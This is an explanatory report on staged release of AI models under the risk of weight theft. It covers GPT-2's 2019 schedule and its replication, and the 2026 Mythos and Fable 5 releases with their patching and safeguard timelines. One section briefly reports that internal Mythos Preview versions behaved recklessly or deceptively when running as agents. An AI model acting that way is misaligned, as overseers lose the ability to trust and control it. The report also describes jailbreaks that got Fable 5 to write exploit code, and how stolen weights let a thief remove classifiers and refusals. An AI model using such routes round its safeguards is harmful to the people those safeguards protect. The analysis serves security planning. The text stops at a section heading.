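# Staged release of AI models when the weights can be stolen

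## What staged release is and what happened with GPT-2

Staged release means giving outsiders access to an AI model in steps, with time between steps to study the model, strengthen what it could break and agree on rules. The schedule is the planned time from first outside access to broad release. The term "staged release" spread from the AI lab OpenAI, which published its text generator GPT-2 in four instalments over nine months in 2019.

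Staged release assumes at every stage that the developer alone decides who has the model. If someone obtains the full model in the second month of a nine-month schedule, the remaining seven months do nothing to slow that person down.

### Weights, hosted access and two meanings of "staged"

A model's weights are the numbers, also called parameters, that training adjusts until the model does its task well. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters; Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Whoever has the file of weights can run the model without the developer and train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. If anyone may download the file, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In the licence for the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI asked people to use the model responsibly and label its output. Shevlane,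 whose thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, knew of no attempt to enforce this request.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud provider runs, and users send requests to the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives three reasons to prefer this: the developer can enforce a use policy, monitor what people do and revoke their access. Trusted access is hosted access for vetted users only, often to a version that refuses less than the public one.

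"Staged release" now covers two different procedures. In 2019 it meant publishing the weights of a family of models, smallest first. Today it usually means gradually opening one hosted model to more people or more kinds of use. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a current example. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the programme checks the identity of people who want a model for risky security work, and it has grown to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies another example, the early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

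The two procedures can also run one after the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first offers hosted access, looks for dangerous abilities, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in that order, with eleven days between hosted access and downloadable weights, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

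The two procedures differ less for a thief than they seem to, because both limit what the developer releases without limiting what can be stolen. A developer that publishes models of increasing size already has the strongest one on its machines when it releases the weaker ones. A developer that gradually widens hosted access serves early vetted users and the general public from the same weights, or close variants of them.

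### The GPT-2 release, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could write coherent passages of a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing at scale. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger models.

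In that first announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months and set out no stages. The term "staged release" came in a May update, in which OpenAI said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each step. OpenAI worked out the schedule as it went along, and in August it was still saying that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan for the last step.

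| Month (2019) | Largest weights published | Share of full size | Published with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, the updated report |

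(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million; the table follows its later figures.)

OpenAI had reasons other than misuse for withholding the model. A senior member of staff told Shevlane that it was also "a symbolic thing", a chance, before the stakes rose, to break the habit of publishing everything. Staff had also read a January 2019 Google post that mentioned generating long, realistic articles, and they wanted to shape the discussion before Google did. The delay could therefore succeed in setting a precedent even if it did very little to prevent misuse.

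While the public had the smaller models, four partners studied the larger ones. Each partner signed a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface to the larger models, or both, according to OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Cornell University studied how readily people believe text from the model. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone has retrained the model on a special subject.

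In Cornell's study, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at 6.07 out of 10, from the 774-million version at 6.72 and from the full model at 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury group's findings were a reason against release. The group retrained GPT-2 on material from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got usable synthetic propaganda for each.

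Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse the model into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources who might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skill who could build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

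OpenAI monitored forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It also found a few explicit plans but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out, and this had not changed by November.

Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments, which fall in the top tier, had experimented with GPT-2. They conceded that such groups are hard to observe and said that OpenAI could not put significant resources into fighting them. They expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers. This leaves a gap for anyone who uses the method today, because forum monitoring reveals least about the groups best able to steal weights.

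### Replication during the schedule

OpenAI's February announcement acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results and publish them. OpenAI claimed only that its strategy would limit the initial set of organisations able to do so and give the field more time for discussion.

Within four months, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never used this type of model before, had tried to replicate GPT-2 by training a version with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent around 200 hours, most of them in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. A Google programme that lends computing power to researchers covered the rest for free. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

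Leahy was still inclined to publish after an hour-long conversation with three OpenAI researchers, but changed his mind after another with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he was persuaded by the argument that someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns and waiting. This argument had little to do with the danger of GPT-2 itself.

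His copy also turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum*, he reported tests, made with OpenAI's help, of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model scored 43.79. On another, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest one OpenAI had published. But he thought the faults were easy to fix, and warned that someone could save a lot of computing by starting from his version.

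In August, after OpenAI's third release, a group at Brown University published the weights of its own model with 1.5 billion parameters (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). Two master's students with no earlier experience of language models had done the work, using cloud computing that they valued at about $50,000. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The group said it published the weights because the model was so easy to replicate that delay could not keep it from the wrong people, while defenders needed it to detect fake text.

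OpenAI had withheld its training data but had described collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved, so the students collected such pages themselves. They took their code from GROVER, a text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose developers had also chosen a staged release. They converted text into numbers with the encoder that OpenAI had published with its small models, so the first stage of OpenAI's release supplied a component of the copy that undercut the last stage. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put downloads of the students' dataset at close to 500,000 a month.

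Others were working privately. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February. It did not name them or say how good their copies were, so some may have been much weaker than the original, as Leahy's was. There may also have been more copies, or better ones, than OpenAI knew of. Solaiman and colleagues said they had been largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got, because researchers keep unpublished work private.

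Protected time is the part of a release schedule that passes before a given class of attacker has the capability in usable form. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts 264 days from the announcement of GPT-2 to the release of its largest weights. By 29 August, day 196, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) had quoted Vanya Cohen as the creator of an open copy. GPT-2's protected time was therefore at most 196 days, or about three quarters of the schedule, against people who could download and run a model but not train one. It was shorter against groups able to train their own, but nobody outside those groups can say by how much.

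OpenAI noted in its final post that others had released larger language models since August. It kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The report concluded that once OpenAI had described the method and published a small model, "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated actors could replicate the results even if OpenAI released nothing more.

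Shevlane explains why this was likely from the start. Staging makes sense only for an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available. GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate because coherent text of that quality was only just coming within reach. But AI research mostly advances in small steps, so an ability that one laboratory can just reach is usually just within reach of several others. The delay therefore depended on the others also holding back. Some did, including the language-tools company Hugging Face, which kept its large version of the model to itself, but one group that disagreed was enough to end the delay.

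### What the nine months achieved

The clearest gain was knowledge of the full model before the public had it. That knowledge came from studies such as Cornell's credibility scores and the Middlebury propaganda experiments, which depended on private access for partners. Publishing the smaller weights showed what ordinary users did with them, which included code completion, help with grammar and a good deal of poetry.

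Detection improved, but not to the level OpenAI thought real use would require. In August it estimated that a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The one it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was too low to rely on alone. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's experiments partly support him, since detectors trained only on small models' output did worse on text from larger ones. But OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so outsiders could train a detector on the full model's output without having its weights. They still could not retrain the model as an attacker would and test their detectors on the result.

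The release also set a precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staging had not been particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that later projects would now see it as an option. Leahy's decision is probably the best evidence that a norm was forming, although he gave up less than he would have if his model had been strong.

Whether the delay prevented any harm is unknown. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but that is equally consistent with the delay having worked, GPT-2 being of little use to spammers, or capable groups using it unobserved. The second explanation has some support. Forum users had the smaller models for months and built nothing harmful that OpenAI could find, and Solaiman and colleagues observed that getting consistently convincing messages out of the model still took a lot of human oversight. A staged release schedule depends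 on predicting when harms will occur, at what scale and how severely. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the release, argued in 2024 that people have a poor record of predicting these things, although soundly reasoned forecasts of AI harms do come true at some point (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

### Four ways of getting a model early

People who had stolen nothing shortened the delay that GPT-2's staged release was meant to provide. Theft is one of four ways someone can get a capability before the developer intended, and planners need to distinguish them because a measure that blocks one may have no effect on another.

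| Route | What the outsider gets | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model, to run and alter at will | Nothing to the copy itself |
| Unauthorised use of hosted access | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Close the account and check its records |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same ability | Stop further collection of outputs; the new model remains |
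| Independent replication | A model of the outsider's own, of uncertain quality | Nothing |

Unauthorised use of hosted access covers stolen passwords, false identities that pass vetting, and legitimate users who let others in. The weights never leave the developer's machines, so the developer can stop the misuse if somebody notices it. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, can be done through accounts that the developer approved, and closing them afterwards does not undo it. It copies only part of the original model's abilities, and the distiller still has to pay for training.

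Others can replicate a model without access to the developer's systems, so better security would not have delayed the Brown students. Publishing less about the method might have, but it would also have made OpenAI's claims harder for researchers to check. Catch-up time is the time others need to reach the same capability without stealing the weights, and it depends on the state of the field as much as on anything the developer does.

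Stealing the weights is faster than any of these and yields the complete model. Leahy and the Brown students needed months after the announcement, and Leahy's model was far weaker than the original. A thief skips the training and gets the original, with every ability the developer was holding back for later stages. The theft can happen any time after the file exists, even before the staged release begins. It doesn't require a break-in, because an insider or a partner with a legitimate copy can pass it on. Weights can also leak during a planned release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after hosted access began. OpenAI had seen the problem in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues included one sentence on security among the lessons from their partnerships, noting that having more partners makes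 it more likely that a hack or leak will release the model early.

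## Setting the purpose and length of each stage

OpenAI worked out the length of GPT-2's stages as it went along. A better plan could start from the work that must be finished during the delay, because three months may be plenty for one task and far too short for another. Developers and governments have used such delays for four purposes: studying the model, repairing software or other defences it could break, adjusting its safeguards, and settling norms or law.

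| Purpose | Finished when | Who defeats it by having a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model | Testers have answered their written questions, and further use brings no new kind of serious behaviour | The public |
| Repairing defences | Users have installed the repairs for a chosen set of flaws | Any capable attacker, even one who keeps the theft secret |
| Adjusting safeguards | Testers fail, after an agreed amount of effort, to get anything seriously harmful past them | The thief at once; everyone else only if the copy becomes public |
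| Settling norms or law | Somebody has a rule, and the authority to apply it to the release | The public |

Suppose a state's intelligence service copies the weights in the second week of a stage and keeps quiet about it. The researchers studying the model still learn just as much, and a legislature writing rules for companies and their customers still has the same months before those customers get the model. The repair work suffers badly, because the service can search for the same flaws that defenders are hurrying to fix. How badly probably depends on the state, since one that already employs first-rate hackers gains mostly speed and scale, while a poorer one gains skills it never had. A copy posted on a public download site would spoil all four kinds of work.

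### The Mythos releases of 2026

The fullest recent case is Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first used an early version internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

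| Date (2026) | Days from announcement | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −42 | Anthropic staff, to an early version |
| 7 April | 0 | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | 56 | About 150 more organisations, each after meeting security requirements |
| 9 June | 63 | The public, to Fable 5; Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | 66 | No customers: Anthropic suspended both new models after a US order |
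| 1 July | 85 | The public again, to Fable 5 |
| 6 October | 182 | Security professionals who qualify, in three tiers |

The 63 days between 7 April and 9 June ended with the release of Fable 5, a later model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never planned to offer generally. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as open to about 200 institutions. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have the model that Anthropic trusted only those institutions to use with fewer safeguards.

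### Time for study

Testers can measure what a model can do fairly quickly. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The security company XBOW had also tested the model on breaking into web applications.

It takes longer to find out how a model behaves when it works alone. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use. Long runs on networked machines were hard to reproduce in a test.

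The test for ending the study stage should therefore measure how much the model has been used, as well as how many days have passed. A planner might require a set number of hours of realistic work without a new kind of serious incident, and restart the count whenever the developer changes the model substantially. Restarting matters because nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview happened with earlier internal versions. Anthropic said the final version was greatly improved but did not claim that reckless or deceptive behaviour had stopped entirely.

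### Time for repairs

After a software flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, the maintainers have to write a patch, and users have to install it. Users are protected only once they install the patch, so a schedule that leaves out installation time will be too short.

By long-standing convention, someone who finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users can update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. Adding 45 days for users to update gives 59 days, so maintainers would have had to hear of a flaw by 11 April for users to be safe from it on 9 June.

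Even that is probably optimistic, since an average time to patch can include only flaws that have already been patched. The security company Tuskira estimated that large companies take three to five months to go from private disclosure to an installed fix, as Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reported. Companies often start work only when a public advisory appears, and testing the patch then commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages and longer for embedded or regulated equipment. By Tuskira's estimate, 63 days was too short to get from private disclosure of a single flaw to an installed fix.

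The number of flaws is a bigger problem than the time each one takes. Anthropic used its models to scan open-source software, and it publishes running totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces the first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
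|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. The number of unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four more years to patch the rest.

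That calculation overstates the danger somewhat, because some reports do not need a patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without outside review, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects and judged one invalid and 11 real but already known, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

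Anthropic's summary lists 629 patches, but VulnCheck, a security company, counts only 217 entries that Anthropic has marked as fixed in its public ledger of individual flaws. Either figure is a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported. VulnCheck also found evidence of attackers using only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This may mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that few attackers can yet exploit them as quickly as a Mythos-class model can. If the model's weights were stolen and attacks using these flaws then increased, that would support the second explanation.

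The open-source totals leave out most of what Glasswing's partners did. By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, and Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, notes that the dashboard does not count the repairs that companies like Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. The security writer Bruce Schneier criticises this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked people to take its data on trust. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how much safer the partners' products became before 9 June.

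The public also could not follow individual repairs as the release approached. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic published its ledger on 22 May and did not update it until about the start of September.

### Time for safeguards

Anthropic tied the public release to safeguards rather than patches. The safeguards on Fable 5 include training the model to decline dangerous requests, analysing past use for signs of misuse, and classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that look harmful. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a small failure would not let anything dangerous through.

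This work was quick compared with software repair. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on it in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations then spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

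Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the models the company tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

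Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. US government researchers tested the safeguards, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Planners can allow roughly three weeks for one round of finding a weakness, fixing it and convincing an outside judge. A less urgent round could take longer, since Anthropic had a commercial product offline and a strong reason to hurry. A safeguards stage that leaves no time for such a round is long enough only if the testers find no weaknesses.

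Safeguards don't stop someone who has stolen the weights, because a thief can run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals. Anthropic could release Fable 5 to the public while about 94% of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched, because the safeguards limited public access to the model's hacking skills. Against a thief, patches are the only remaining protection. A developer that relies on safeguards while flaws remain unpatched needs to be more confident that nobody will steal the model, and should say so in its plan.

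### Time for norms and law

Governments can act within hours if they already have the power. The June order to Anthropic took effect immediately. New rules take longer. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, 56 days after the Glasswing announcement, and Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed the approach behind it. Legislation is slower still. House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, and in September senators were debating a power to block unsafe releases. CNA reported on 28 October, 204 days after the Glasswing announcement, that lawmakers had not moved forward on the Senate proposal.

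Few developers could hold a model back until a statute passes, so a plan whose stated purpose is "time for regulation" will usually end before the regulation arrives. A rule that companies and agencies can agree on between themselves is a more realistic goal. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic drafted a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and outlined it within three weeks. The scale was still a proposal, but specific enough for another company or an official to apply or reject.

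Norms and laws also hold up best after a secret theft. A state that has stolen a model will not obey rules about who may use it, but the rules can still govern every company and customer that has not stolen it. The rules lose most of their force if the weights become public before the rules take effect, because there is no longer a release to control.

### Adaptation buffers and differential access

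*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), published the day before Fable 5, describes one thing this kind of delay can provide: an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, in which society can prepare. The buffer ends when people can get the capability from anyone, so it can be shorter than a developer's schedule. Ee and Kraprayoon say that open-weight models have tended to lag the best models by about eight months.

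Differential access means giving defenders better or earlier access to a capability than attackers have. Ee and Kraprayoon, who introduced the term in 2025, stress that the gap between the two sides is what matters, and that limiting access to a few users is only one way to widen it. Giving working tools to more defenders also widens it. Theft narrows the gap by giving attackers access, so defenders who have already put their own access to use lose less when a model is stolen.

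Their main argument is that developers and governments will waste the time gained by restricting access unless they do three things with it. Their comparison is with a pandemic lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people had taken them, so reopening led to a devastating wave of deaths.

For AI, the equivalent of the vaccination campaign begins with triage, or deciding which defenders to help first. Triage could favour companies such as cloud providers, whose improvements reach many customers at once, or it could favour power, water, transport and communications, where a failure does the most harm. The next step is translation, or turning a model into tools that a hospital or water utility can safely run. The last step is distribution, which includes sending engineers to organisations that cannot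 afford to hire them.

Glasswing did reasonably well on triage. Its June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people.

The evidence on tools supports Ee and Kraprayoon more strongly. In three weeks, customers of the scanning product Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is worse at finding flaws than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The flaws may also have differed in difficulty, but a gap that large suggests that the people available to make repairs mattered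 more than the strength of the model.

Distribution was the weakest part. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, so it budgeted up to 25 times as much for finding flaws as for helping volunteers deal with them. In October it began offering open-source projects free scans, but the service is meant for teams that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, so the projects with the longest backlogs are the least likely to qualify.

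Ee and Kraprayoon make the same complaint about OpenAI, whose Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives qualifying defenders several levels of access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration" and argued for wide distribution with graduated safeguards, while Anthropic started with a small group.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI has been rolling out GPT-6 Astra in stages since September, and Anthropic's October programme sorts security professionals into three tiers.

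Unlike a stage, a tier has no end date. Users enter when they qualify, and repairs can continue for as long as the developer keeps the tier closed to others. The drawback is that the ability stays restricted for longer, which makes the weights more attractive to steal.

### How a schedule goes wrong

A release schedule can set a date for ending a stage without setting a test that must be passed first. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop them, and a week later it released Fable 5. The safeguards may well have been nearly complete and the June wording merely cautious, but outsiders could not tell because Anthropic had not published a measure of "strong enough".

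Without such a measure, people disagreed about how serious the jailbreaks were. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the model's restrictions as defeated. Anthropic called the known jailbreaks minor, while the government took the Amazon report seriously enough to restrict the product.

Anthropic's draft severity scale could supply the missing test. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If other models can do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, the researchers' technique scores low on the first criterion. To use the scale as an exit test, a developer would have to decide in advance what score stops a release and name someone else to do the scoring. That might not have prevented the June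 order, whose letter gave no details of the government's concern, but it would have given both sides something specific to argue about.

Some of the time in a schedule can also go unused. On 22 May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By 2 November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings of all severities, and 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route. Other people had already reported some of the rest. For the others, the head start was passing while maintainers did not know about the flaws.

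VulnCheck found that ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It had warned that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Record-keeping probably explains part of this sudden jump. Still, if honest researchers are finding the same flaws independently, a capable attacker could too.

Simple arithmetic can reveal this waste before a stage begins. Anthropic estimated on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, so the head start could end as early as 2 December. On 22 May it knew of 1,357 serious open-source flaws, including 827 it had not reported, and maintainers had patched 75. That left 1,282 flaws to patch in the 194 days before 2 December. Allowing 45 days for users to install the last patches leaves 149 days to write them, which requires 8.6 patches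 a day. Over the following months, maintainers patched about 3.2 flaws a day, counting flaws of every severity.

A planner with those numbers could pay for enough help to nearly triple the pace of repair, or plan the stage around fixing the worst 480 or so flaws. Lengthening the stage would also work in theory, but only if nobody steals the model or builds an equally capable one in the extra months.

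## Estimating how soon the weights could be taken

On 22 May, Anthropic had 194 days left for its repair work, but that time was fully useful only if nobody copied the model sooner. To judge this kind of risk, a planner needs to estimate the theft lag, which is the time between the weights being finished and an outsider having a copy. A planner can say which attackers could plausibly have a copy during the schedule, and how early, although nobody can predict the date of a theft. This requires a start date, a list of everyone who holds the weights, a judgement about which attackers each holder can keep out, and a range of dates for each kind of attacker.

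### Starting the clock

The theft lag starts when training produces the weights, which can be well before the first stage. For the Mythos-class models, 105 days passed between the first internal use and the public release, and 42 of them (40%) came before the announcement.

The theft lag minus the days of internal use gives the day of the schedule on which the theft happens. Suppose staff use a model for 42 days before the first stage. With a theft lag of 60 days, the thief gets a copy on day 18 of the schedule, and with a lag of 30 days, 12 days before the schedule begins.

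Developers usually have several versions of a model, so they also have to decide which one to count the time from. It should be the earliest version with the ability that the schedule is meant to hold back. A better version adds something new to steal, but it doesn't restart the count, because anyone who took the earlier file still has it.

### Listing who holds a copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It names five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. The table adds when each setting matters in a staged release and who belongs on the list.

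| Where the weights are | When this matters | Who to list |
|---|---|---|
| Training systems | Before the model is finished, if unfinished versions are already capable | Training staff, data centre operators |
| Research systems | From the first capable version | Researchers who retrain or test the model |
| Internal use | Often weeks before the first stage | Staff and contractors who run the service |
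| Hosted access for outsiders | Every stage | The same people, plus any cloud provider |
| Another organisation's own computers | Only if the developer hands over a copy | That organisation's staff and suppliers |

This list should be much shorter than the list of people who use the model because, as RAND points out, most uses don't require the ability to read the whole weights file. A partner that runs the model on its own computers belongs on this list, since it has the full weights and probably protects them less well than the developer does. A partner with hosted access belongs on a list of possible misusers instead.

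RAND warns that a thief can still get the weights from a neglected extra copy even if the developer protects all the others thoroughly. It therefore treats gathering the copies onto a few closely monitored systems as a basic step that other protections depend on.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer can't keep weights secure unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Whoever is right, a planner should allow for an earlier theft if 400 people have access than if 20 do, other things being equal.

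### Matching protection to attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
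| OC1 | One, with some professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
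| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. For example, an SL3 system can likely stop attackers in OC3 and lower classes. RAND describes the top level more cautiously, saying that a developer "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most OC5 operations.

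OC3 covers both criminal groups, which have money and skill but start outside the company, and insiders, who may have neither but already have access. RAND puts them together because defending against either costs about the same. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer at SL2 should therefore assume that a determined employee could take the weights.

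RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 the weights are also kept on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in production use. That exception is a problem for staged release, because hosted access is production use. RAND said in 2024 that developers would need new kinds of hardware to serve a model to customers at SL5.

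The time column describes the effort an operation can draw on, not how long a theft will take. OC4 operations are listed at a year, but one could succeed in its first month, so a nine-month schedule may not be safe from them. States also reuse tools and access that they built for earlier operations. Most importantly, an attacker can start before the weights exist. According to RAND, most groups of the kind that states sponsor go undetected for years. If one of them is already inside a company when training ends, the theft lag could be close to zero.

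A security level also describes how a system would probably fare against one operation, while a developer may face many. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the developer or teach the attacker something, but the overall chance of theft still grows with the number of attempts. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets.

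Brown and colleagues reported in 2026 that model weights compress well, which shortens a theft. File size therefore gives less protection than RAND assumed when it expected the largest models, which take up terabytes, to be easier to guard because copying them is easier to notice.

RAND mostly assumes that any state trying to steal the weights is foreign. It adds that developers will find it much harder to protect the weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic organisations. A planner in such a country should add the home government to the list of attackers, probably near the top.

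### The levels developers have reached

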